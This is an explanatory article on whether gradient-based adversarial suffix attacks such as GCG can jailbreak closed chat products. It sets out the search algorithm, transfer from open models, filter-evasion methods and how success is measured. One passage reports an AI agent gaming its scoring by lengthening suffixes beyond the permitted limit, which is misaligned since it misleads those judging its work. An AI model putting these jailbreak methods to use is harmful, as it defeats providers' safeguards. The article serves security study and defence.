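# Can gradient-based suffix attacks work against chat products that hide their logits?

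## How suffix attacks work and what a chat product hides

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. The companies behind the well-known models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or break-ins. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, mostly as role-play or trick framings. An adversarial suffix is a jailbreak that a search program finds. It is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that the attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request.

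*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the model's gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. This makes it a white-box attack, as opposed to a black-box attack, which has no access to the weights. Consumer chat products such as ChatGPT keep the weights on the company's servers and send the user only text, so GCG cannot run on them directly. Whether an attacker can get around this depends on what the search needs from the model at each step.

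### Tokens, logits and gradients

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 3 models and about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3. For each position in its reply, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The software picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is close to 0 for a nearly certain token and strongly negative for an unlikely one.

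A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens: "Sure", "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "The". The table shows the model's scores for the first token of its reply to a harmful request, before and after the attacker replaces one token of the suffix.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Log-probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
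| "Sure" | 1 | 4% | −3.17 | 3 | 24% | −1.41 |
| "I" | 4 | 84% | −0.17 | 4 | 67% | −0.41 |
| "The" | 2 | 11% | −2.17 | 2 | 9% | −2.41 |

The attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure", so the loss to minimize is the negative log-probability of "Sure". The swap cuts this loss from 3.17 to 1.41, but the most likely reply still begins with "I", and someone who sees only text will most probably read a refusal both before and after the swap. A GCG run adds up hundreds of such gains, and most of them don't visibly change the reply.

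A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. The slope for a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if it is the target token. In the toy model before the swap, the slopes are −0.96 for "Sure", +0.84 for "I" and +0.11 for "The", so the loss falls if the logit of "Sure" goes up or either of the others goes down. The attacker can change only the input tokens, so they need slopes for the input. Backpropagation computes these by working back from the logits through every layer of the network. Running the model once on a text, called a forward pass, is enough to get the loss. Getting the gradient also takes a backward pass, which requires the weights.

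### The GCG search, step by step

Before the search starts, the attacker chooses how the reply should begin. Zou and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the user's request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer, because that would prescribe one wording when many would do and would tie the suffix to a single request. They also decided against the word "Sure" alone, because a suffix could make it likely by changing the subject to something harmless.

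The loss is the negative log-probability of this whole opening, given the request and the suffix:

L = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

A model produces text one token at a time, so L is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens of the opening, each computed as in the toy example.

Minimising L is hard because tokens are discrete. Nobody can nudge a word slightly in a good direction; one token has to give way to another. For a suffix of 20 tokens and Gemma 3's vocabulary there are about 5.2 million possible single swaps, and testing them all would take 5.2 million forward passes for one improvement. GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of that work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, breaks one round of the search into four operations, given here with Zou and colleagues' settings:

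1. The program writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass then gives the slope of the loss for every entry, which amounts to a rough score for every possible token at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position the program keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes, those that should lower the loss most. This is the top-k shortlist, and it holds 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
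3. The program draws a random batch of 512 candidates from the shortlist. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
4. The program runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes the exact loss of each, and keeps the candidate with the lowest. This is the greedy part.

The round then repeats from the new suffix, for 500 rounds in all. The shortlist is only an informed guess, because a slope describes a very small movement and replacing a token is a large jump, so each round needs the exact evaluation.

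GCG is largely based on an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues instead drew candidates from all positions at once. With the same batch size, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, print an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, and GCG did so in 57%.

Finding one suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidate evaluations and 500 backward passes. Zou and colleagues describe the forward evaluations as by far the larger part of the computation. With an open model, an attacker can run the search on a rented or owned graphics processor, and no outside company sees the queries. Cakar and colleagues timed ordinary GCG at 81 minutes on their hardware with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while their own variant, Soft-GCG, took about two and a half minutes. Soft-GCG keeps a blend of the whole vocabulary at each position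 instead of swapping tokens. It adjusts the blend smoothly by gradient and gradually forces it towards a single token. This makes the search much faster but more dependent on gradients, which now drive every update.

GCG itself uses the gradient only to build the shortlist, then chooses among the 512 candidates using only the loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this division, although its aim was speed. It replaced the true gradient with a linear prediction from the model's internal activations and left the exact evaluation of candidates unchanged. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rate on the open model Qwen2.5-3B was 49.4% with true gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. Random suffixes, without any search, reached 5.9% and 8.1% on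 the two models, respectively.

So a fairly crude shortlist is enough if the attacker can measure the loss precisely. A chat user still cannot run GCG this way, because the predictor reads activations inside the model, and Ciosek and colleagues had to compute true gradients to fit it. But the result suggests that the loss is more useful to an attacker than the gradients, which is why searches guided by log-probabilities are a serious alternative where an interface returns them.

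### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix that works for only one request on one model is of little use to anyone else, so Zou and colleagues also trained universal suffixes. The search runs as before, except that the program sums the gradients from several requests to make the shortlist and sums the losses to choose from it. It first scales each gradient to the same length so that no single request dominates.

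The program starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with the full set. Several models can be added to the sum in the same way if they share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), because their gradients then refer to the same list of tokens.

Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, first with two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, and then with two sizes of Guanaco, another open model, as well. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of requests and models. With all 25 requests included, testing one candidate takes 25 evaluations per model, so a run of 500 rounds on four models needs at most 25.6 million evaluations. The real number is lower because the attack adds the requests one at a time. The researchers hoped that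 a suffix that works on several models might also work on a closed model that nobody outside the company can search.

### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack obtains the forbidden output, as judged by a stated rule. If an attack succeeds on 17 of 50 requests, its ASR is 34%. The test requests and the judging rule vary a good deal from one paper to the next.

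Attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare partly because attempts are counted differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three common methods: the average over all attempts, success on any of N attempts with one attack, and success with any of several variants of the attack. These methods can give very different rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. They also gave Llama 2 50 plain harmful requests, without any attack. The ASR, according to their strictest judge for that model, was 0% with one answer per request and 50% with 100.

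The judge is the other source. The cheapest rule looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success, including replies that are nonsense or off the subject. Zou and colleagues set a higher bar for harmful behaviours, a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, and allowed for human judgment in deciding it. More recent work tends to use a second language model or a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG with 250 rounds against three open models and applied three judges. Their figures for GCG, set beside those for the same requests with no attack, are these:

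| Model | Judge | No attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Refusal phrases | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 2-7B | Trained classifier | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2-7B | Language model | 0% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refusal phrases | 30% | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B | Trained classifier | 4% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | Language model | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal phrases | 8% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained classifier | 0% | 24% |
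| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0% | 28% |

In the Vicuna rows, GCG's attack success rate (ASR) is 90% when responses are checked for refusal phrases, but 34% when a language model judges them. Vicuna already answered 24% of the requests without a suffix, so by the language model's judgments the suffix gained only five requests out of 50. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) interprets ASR together with the no-attack rate for this reason.

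Using one judge for everything would not remove the problem, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a worked example in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs, yet their expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. Small gaps between published rates therefore mean very little. A gap as large as 90% versus 4% is probably meaningful, once the judge and the search budget are known.

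### White-box results from 2023 to 2026

The original GCG results are now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 harmful behaviours in AdvBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose, and searched for a separate suffix for each. The attack succeeded on 99% of the behaviours against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A universal suffix trained on 25 behaviours worked on 98% of 100 new behaviours for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2.

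Some later tests of the same algorithm on the same Llama-2 model found much lower success rates. Cakar and colleagues trained a universal suffix for 200 rounds and got 76% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 0% by the HarmBench classifier. Requests without a suffix scored 39% by the refusal-phrase measure. Their run was shorter than Zou and colleagues', so it does not refute the older figure, but it shows how a short search can produce a suffix that removes the apology from the reply without making the reply harmful.

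Newer and larger open models have mostly held up better against plain GCG. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. With GPT-4o as judge, the ASR was 4.0% on AdvBench and 12.3% on a set of requests for harmful code, compared with 62.6% on AdvBench for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Cakar and colleagues, using Soft-GCG, also found that ASR fell with model size within the Gemma 3 family. Judged by checking for refusal phrases, it was 58% at 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion.

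*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that universal GCG suffixes trained against Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters got the models to answer, but the answers were about Marvel characters or fitness tips. The replies averaged below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B under the same procedure. The Qwen result resembles what Zou and colleagues had feared from a target that was too short, where the suffix produces an agreeable opening but the model doesn't go on to answer the request.

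The evidence that size protects a model is limited. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models present the search with a more irregular landscape, but they tested only 100 candidates per round for 200 rounds. That is 20,000 evaluations, about a thirteenth of the original budget. Cakar and colleagues also had limited compute, and they note that Gemma 3's large vocabulary makes their method's task harder regardless of safety training. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, GCG's success rate fell from 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, which is nearly the same size but a year newer. Better safety training is at least as likely as size to explain why some models resist the attack.

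The strongest reason to distrust low GCG figures is that better search methods now exist. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool, designed new search algorithms. It started with the code and results of 33 published methods, then repeatedly wrote a variant, tested it under a fixed compute budget and used the result to plan the next one. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The algorithms were tested on 40 harmful queries that the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method, a GCG descendant called I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of them. Algorithms from two independent runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%.

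*Claudini* attributes most of the agent's gain to recombining known techniques and tuning their settings, though the agent also found a few newer ways to restart stalled searches. Late in one run, it began to exploit the scoring, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted 30 tokens, which improved the training figures but did not improve results on held-out queries. Even so, a jump from 47.5% to 80% mostly through recombination and tuning implies that the published methods had been performing well below their potential, so the 4% on GPT-OSS-20B may not be a ceiling.

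The two numbers are still not comparable. An attack on the safeguard model succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe, a short verdict that the attacker can specify in full beforehand. An attack on a chat model succeeds if the model goes on to write a harmful answer, most of which is not included in the loss. A second experiment in *Claudini* has the same limitation. Algorithms that agents had developed on other models forced Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against hostile instructions, to print one chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. The search algorithms carried over to the new model, but each suffix still came from a fresh search using that model's own gradients.

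### What each level of access reveals

Attacks require different levels of access to a model, ranging from its full weights to only a chat window. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) classes GCG as white-box, AutoDAN as gray-box and PAIR as black-box. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm and ranks them by their loss, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after reading the target's replies. For closed models, the practical distinction is between the application programming interface (API), a paid connection for software, and the consumer app or website, though both may lead to the same model. The table describes the typical case at each level of access, but individual providers differ.

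| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can set | What remains of GCG on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Logits, gradients and all internal activations | Exact tokens, system prompt, sampling | The whole search |
| API with log-probabilities | Reply text and the log-probabilities of some tokens | Message text, usually a system prompt and some sampling settings | Part of the candidate scoring, without the gradient shortlist |
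| API with text only | Reply text | As above | No search; only a test of finished suffixes |
| Chat window | Reply text, if no filter has stopped it | Message text | No search; a test of finished suffixes under caps and account rules |

The last two rows look mathematically alike, but a chat window adds practical limits, and several of them interfere even with a finished suffix.

A chat box accepts text, but GCG outputs a list of token numbers. The attacker has to convert these to text, and the provider's tokenizer may then split that text into different tokens. *Claudini*'s random targets exclude token sequences that this round trip would change. They also exclude control tokens, the reserved markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Many APIs accept only text too, so they present the same obstacle.

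Chat users cannot control the sampling either, because the provider fixes settings such as temperature, which determines how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Zou and colleagues used zero for the GPT and Claude models so that each test had one definite result. For Google's PaLM 2, they kept the random default and counted an attack as successful if any of eight replies complied. In a chat window, replies to the same suffix can vary, so a single refusal or success does not show how reliably the suffix works.

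Chat products also usually hide the system prompt, a block of instructions that the provider places before the user's message. Zou and colleagues note that a chatbot always receives the user's words embedded in a longer prompt like this. The loss depends on the whole prompt. An attacker searching on an open model can reproduce the surrounding text exactly, but has to guess it for a chat product, and the provider can change it at any time.

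A server-side filter is a separate check, usually a classifier, that the provider runs on prompts or replies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open model made for this. When a filter blocks a prompt, the user does not learn whether the chat model would have answered it. People also commonly use chat products through an account, which links their messages and which the provider can close.

Message caps limit how much a user can send in a given period. At an assumed cap of 100 messages a day, the 512 evaluations in a single GCG round would take more than five days, and a full run of 256,000 would take about seven years, even if each reply revealed the loss. Testing a suffix already found on an open model takes one message.

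## Three views on whether these attacks reach chat products

Everyone in this debate accepts that GCG cannot run on a chat product. They disagree about what an attacker can do instead. The transfer view is that an attacker can find a suffix on an open model and paste it into the product. The laboratory view is that gradient-based suffixes rarely matter outside research, because finding them requires model weights and a lot of computation, and they transfer poorly to defended systems. The monitoring view is that hiding the logits slows automated search but doesn't stop it, so providers have to look for attacks across many queries. These labels are for convenience, and some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

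### The transfer view

Zou and colleagues made the original case. It rests on four premises:

1. An attacker can always find some model whose gradients they can compute, because companies publish the weights of capable models.
2. A search on that surrogate model can produce ordinary text, which anyone can type or paste into a chat box.
3. A suffix that works on several surrogates and many requests will often work on a closed model too. This is a transfer attack.
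4. Trying a finished suffix takes only a few messages.

If all four hold, hiding the logits takes away nothing that the attacker needs.

The second premise explains a choice in GCG's design. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-author of the GCG paper, named three ingredients of the attack: an objective, an optimisation procedure and a way to transfer the result. Soft prompting, which adjusts the numbers that represent the input rather than the words themselves, would make the optimisation easier. But nobody can feed such numbers to GPT, so Kolter and his co-authors searched over real tokens.

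The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Zou and colleagues reported transfer rates from 86.6% on GPT-3.5 down to 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a success if any of their suffixes worked. On a page with the same title as Kolter's talk, published by the security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues write that they copied prompts verbatim from open models into ChatGPT and that the attacks transferred "for reasons not fully understood". This weakens the argument as a forecast, because without an explanation of why suffixes transferred in 2023, it is hard to know which later models they should still work on.

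The fourth premise is better supported. To get those best rates, Zou and colleagues tried at most four suffixes on each request, three short ones and a longer one made by joining them. A user could do that within almost any message cap.

Zou and colleagues also argued from the history of image recognition, where researchers have long known that small changes to a picture can make a model misclassify it. The best defences take a lot of computation, make the model worse on normal pictures and protect only against narrowly defined attacks, so almost nobody uses them. If language models follow the same pattern, blocking one suffix will leave many others. They left open whether this precedent would hold.

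The paper has less evidence from actual chat products than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the suffix worked in the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. But the researchers measured success rates for the GPT and Claude models at a fixed temperature, which a chat window doesn't let users set. The paper's examples from the chat interfaces are screenshots of successful exchanges. In the Claude 2 example, the researchers first had to play a word game with the model that replaced key terms in the request, so the result did not come from the suffix alone.

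A more recent statement of the transfer view appears in the description of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from 24 September 2026 with Matt Fredrikson, a co-author of the GCG paper and now Gray Swan's chief executive. The description mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", without naming the models or giving a date. It most likely refers to the 2023 work, because it uses the past tense and then moves on to attackers trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It is therefore poor evidence that suffixes from small models transferred to the leading systems of September 2026.

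Fredrikson also has a commercial interest. Gray Swan sells a filter called Cygnal and red-teaming, which means trying to break a system to find its weaknesses. Customers who think that models are easy to break have more reason to buy either product. That doesn't make him wrong, and his company sees more attempted attacks than most academic groups do. But in Latent Space's June 2026 interview, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, he and Kolter say they now use a different method, which is to train a family of models called Shade to attack other models. Fredrikson says the company still finds ways to jailbreak the models that leading laboratories bring to it. If pasted suffixes from open models reliably jailbroke those models, Gray Swan would have less need to train specialised attackers, although Shade also attacks agents that use tools, which is harder.

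The Gray Swan page calls GCG and its variants a state-of-the-art way to break safeguards automatically. The page has no date, but it says the 2023 paper received over 400 citations in less than a year, so the claim probably dates from 2024.

### The laboratory view

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), who wanted a better attack, make the fullest recent case against gradient attacks in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They list six properties that an attack needs if it is to measure the safety of a deployed system: it should work without access to the weights, transfer to other models and requests, adapt to the target, need little human effort, need little computation, and produce replies that are actually harmful.

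Limbach and colleagues argue that gradient attacks fail most of these tests. The most capable models are closed, so attackers cannot run the search on them. Even an attacker with the weights would often have to get past separate filters on the prompt and the reply, and may not be able to compute gradients through the whole system. The attacker could instead prepare the suffix on another model, but Limbach and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks generally transfer poorly, citing a 2025 study by Meade, Patel and Reddy. They also object that the search usually targets an agreeable opening, which can still lead to a useless answer.

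Their experiments support part of this. They tested three attacks on open models, using 60 harmful requests and allowing 512 replies per request. An attack succeeded if StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored a reply above 0.8 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. GCG had full access to the weights. AmpleGCG is a model trained to generate suffixes that should transfer. Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), the researchers' own method, trains an attacker model using only the target's text replies and a judge's scores for them.

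| Target | GCG | AmpleGCG | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 23% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a filter | Not applicable | 0% | 55% |
| Llama 3-8B | 53% | 2% | 73% |
| Llama 3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| The same, with a filter | Not applicable | 0% | 35% |
| Llama 3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| Llama 3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 0% | 57% |

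Circuit Breakers and the two kinds of adversarial training are extra training meant to harden a model against attacks. GCG did badly against all three, even with access to the hardened model's gradients. A suffix prepared on another model would presumably do no better.

The results with filters are less clear. "Not applicable" means the researchers didn't run GCG against the filtered system, so whether it would fail is unknown. An attacker could still find a suffix on plain Qwen and paste it into the filtered version. AmpleGCG's fall from 23% to 0% on Qwen suggests that the filter would catch most such suffixes. AmpleGCG also scored zero on the filtered Llama model, but it had already scored zero without the filter, so that result doesn't show whether the filter helped.

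In the same paper, Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on the open model Qwen2.5-32B and then used it against GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model served through an API with its own content filter. It succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts each, compared with 85.0% for a version trained on GLM itself. Human checks lowered these estimates, but the success rate remained high. The attack was tested through an API rather than in a chat product, and IHO's prompts come from a trained attacker model, not a gradient search over suffix tokens. The laboratory view is therefore defensible as a claim about GCG-style suffixes, but these results contradict any broader claim that open models are useless for preparing attacks on closed ones.

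*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also supports the narrower claim. It calls current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommends methods that work directly on text. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. The researcher Rico Angell said in a February 2026 talk recorded by the research group Bau Lab (2026) that he thinks GCG attacks don't work so well on most models nowadays.

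### The monitoring view

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, agree that GCG and attacks that read log-probabilities require more information than a real attacker has. But they conclude that attackers need a different algorithm, and they built one.

Davies and colleagues start from the fact that a provider cannot easily hide whether its filter blocked a message. Each query therefore gives the attacker one bit of information, and a search guided only by such outcomes is called a decision-based attack. The bit is usually useless, because a strong filter blocks every early attempt and the attacker cannot tell which one came closest. Davies and colleagues get around this by testing each change on messages that the filter only just blocks or only just allows,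 where a small improvement can change the outcome. They move gradually from easy messages to the real harmful request. The strings they found also worked on requests that the search had never used.

If that is right, improving a filter's judgement of single messages will not remove the signal, because any filter has borderline cases. However, the search takes a very large number of queries, and the filter flags many of them. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, in which the provider looks for suspicious patterns across many queries.

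They report success against two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, after hundreds of thousands of queries to each. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the method on three Claude models and found that 92–100% of the attack prompts got past the latest filter, while the models' performance fell by less than 5%. It concludes that a well-resourced attacker can run black-box optimisation against deployed safeguards.

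"Well-resourced" is an important qualification because, according to UK AISI's own summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the method took months to develop and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The attack assumes API access and a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. It searches for a prefix that gets the request past the filter, while a simple jailbreak written by a person gets past the chat model's own refusals. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an automated search for odd-looking strings can succeed without logits, but it does not show anyone recreating GCG against a chat model from its text replies.

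### Why a failed attack proves little

*The Attacker Moves Second* supports the monitoring view with a more general argument. Nasr and colleagues apply a standard from computer security, that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and adapts to it. They point out that researchers usually test language-model defences with old lists of jailbreak prompts, or with a generic attack such as GCG run with little compute. A low success rate in such a test may only mean that the attack was weak.

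To demonstrate this, they chose 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, and adapted an attack to each. The attacks came from a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The automated attacks all follow the same loop: propose candidate prompts, score them, and use the best to make the next set. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

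A result on the Circuit Breakers defence bears directly on the laboratory view. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against it, while Limbach and colleagues measured 0% for GCG. The test sets and judges differ, but a gap that size probably comes from the attacks themselves, so GCG's failure is weak evidence that the model is safe. Gradient attacks can also succeed against a defence. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with one against RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, and 98% with their reinforcement-learning attack.

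The paper is weaker evidence about chat products than its headline suggests. Most of its tests concerned prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, rather than jailbreaks by the user. When the researchers attacked filters, they guided the search with the filter's confidence score, which a chat product doesn't show. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be. That is a reasonable way to judge a defence, but it leaves out message caps and account bans, which protect a product by making attacks harder.

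The human results carry over better to chat products because the participants needed no scores from inside the system. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case despite limited feedback.

### Where they agree

Both sides accept that people can jailbreak chat models, so the open question is what an automated suffix adds for someone who could write a clever prompt instead. Davies and colleagues relied on a human-written jailbreak for the chat model, and UK AISI calls such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the filters. Zou and colleagues found that when a suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one of them could usually make it work by spending no more than 30 seconds rewording the request.

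These sources also broadly agree on defence. Nasr and colleagues describe filters as useful but limited. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's filter, says that continued testing will probably find weaknesses in it, and suggests monitoring for new jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. UK AISI wants several layers of defence so that an attacker cannot optimise against a single point of failure.

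All three camps also see reason to limit queries to the target. Limbach and colleagues say an attack that needs many queries risks detection, and they cite Zou and colleagues' use of surrogate models as one way to need fewer. The leading critics of gradient attacks thus accept one of the transfer view's premises.

### Four questions that divide them

The remaining dispute is over four questions of fact. The table lists the answers that supporters of each view should expect. Some answers are inferred from the authors' arguments, since not every author addresses every question.

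| Question | Transfer view | Laboratory view | Monitoring view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do suffixes made on open models still work on closed ones? | Yes, often enough to be worth a few messages | Rarely, especially on hardened or filtered models | No firm prediction |
| How much does a text reply reveal? | Whether a finished suffix worked, which is enough | Too little to run GCG | As little as one bit, which is enough for a slow search |
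| What do server-side filters stop? | Not enough suffixes to make the attack pointless | Most suffixes | Many ready-made attacks, but not one optimised against the filter |
| How many queries does an account survive? | Enough to test a few suffixes | Too few for a search | Too few for a search, if the provider monitors across queries |

The question of transfer comes first because a clear yes would make two of the other questions much less important. An attacker with a working suffix doesn't need to learn from refusals or keep an account open for long. If suffixes no longer transfer, the attacker has to search on the target itself, and success then depends on how much they can learn from each reply and how many replies they can collect.

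The laboratory and monitoring views disagree less than they seem to about the value of text replies. Limbach and colleagues' own attacker learned only from the target's text and a judge's scores, so an attacker can evidently learn something from replies. The two views actually disagree about how many messages this takes.

Filters are the hardest problem for the transfer view, whose main evidence dates from 2023. There is no particular reason why a suffix optimised to make a chat model comply should also make a separate filter classify a harmful request as harmless. Defenders of the view can reply that filters are neural networks too, with similar weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues argue. But the suffix would have to work on both systems at once, and the attacker may have no open copy of the filter to optimise against.

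The laboratory and monitoring views lead to similar predictions about account bans. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during early experiments, although they had a research grant for red-teaming, and UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. On the laboratory view, bans are one more obstacle that attackers already face, while on the monitoring view they are a protection that exists only where the provider has built it. This protection can miss someone who prepares a suffix on their own computer, because the search produces no flags and the attacker may send only one or two messages to the product, which gives batch-level monitoring very little to detect. The monitoring view therefore also has to consider whether suffixes still transfer, even though its holders' own attack doesn't depend on transfer.

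## Whether suffixes made on open models still work on closed ones

Suffixes made on open models worked on several closed models in 2023, but they have mostly failed in the few published tests on closed models from 2025. Those tests are limited, and whether a better-prepared suffix could still work depends on why suffixes transfer between models.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues trained two suffixes on the Vicuna models, using different random seeds, and a third on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They tested each suffix, and all three joined into one, on 388 harmful requests they had not used in training. The table gives the share of requests each closed model complied with.

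| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request, with an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
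| The three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures follow the paper's results table. Its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

People usually quote the bottom row, which allows up to four attempts per request. With a single short suffix, an attacker would have succeeded on a third to a half of requests with GPT-3.5 and about a third with GPT-4. The PaLM 2 figure allows even more chances, up to 32 per request, because the model gave eight replies to each prompt. The 2.1% for Claude 2 amounts to about eight requests out of 388.

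Even so, one suffix raised GPT-3.5's compliance from 1.8% to 47.4%, far more than asking the model to begin with "Sure, here's" did. But no suffix was best on every model. Adding the Guanaco models to the training raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes into one string greatly raised compliance on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer string and replied with a request for clarification.

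The percentages almost certainly come from APIs, since the researchers name dated model versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and their only evidence from the chat interfaces is the screenshots discussed earlier. They also note that Claude's chat interface seemed to have a content filter that its API lacked, so the 2.1% is probably for the easier target. Before publishing, they sent their results to the companies, and they expected the paper's examples to stop working.

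### Tests on newer closed models

Researchers soon found ways to make suffixes transfer better. In 2024, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported a version of GCG that also tries to stop the model from refusing. On Llama 3, it raised the success rate from 2% to over 56%. The same suffixes worked less well on each newer OpenAI model, succeeding on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. The attack did not need log-probabilities from the closed models or any change to their system prompts.

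*SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes collected from three open model families, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The generated suffixes worked on nearly every request to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but this is weak evidence about current models because GPT-3.5 was already the easiest commercial target in 2023. On GPT-4o, an older generator's success depended heavily on which open models its training suffixes came from, so an attacker who fails with one open model may do better with another.

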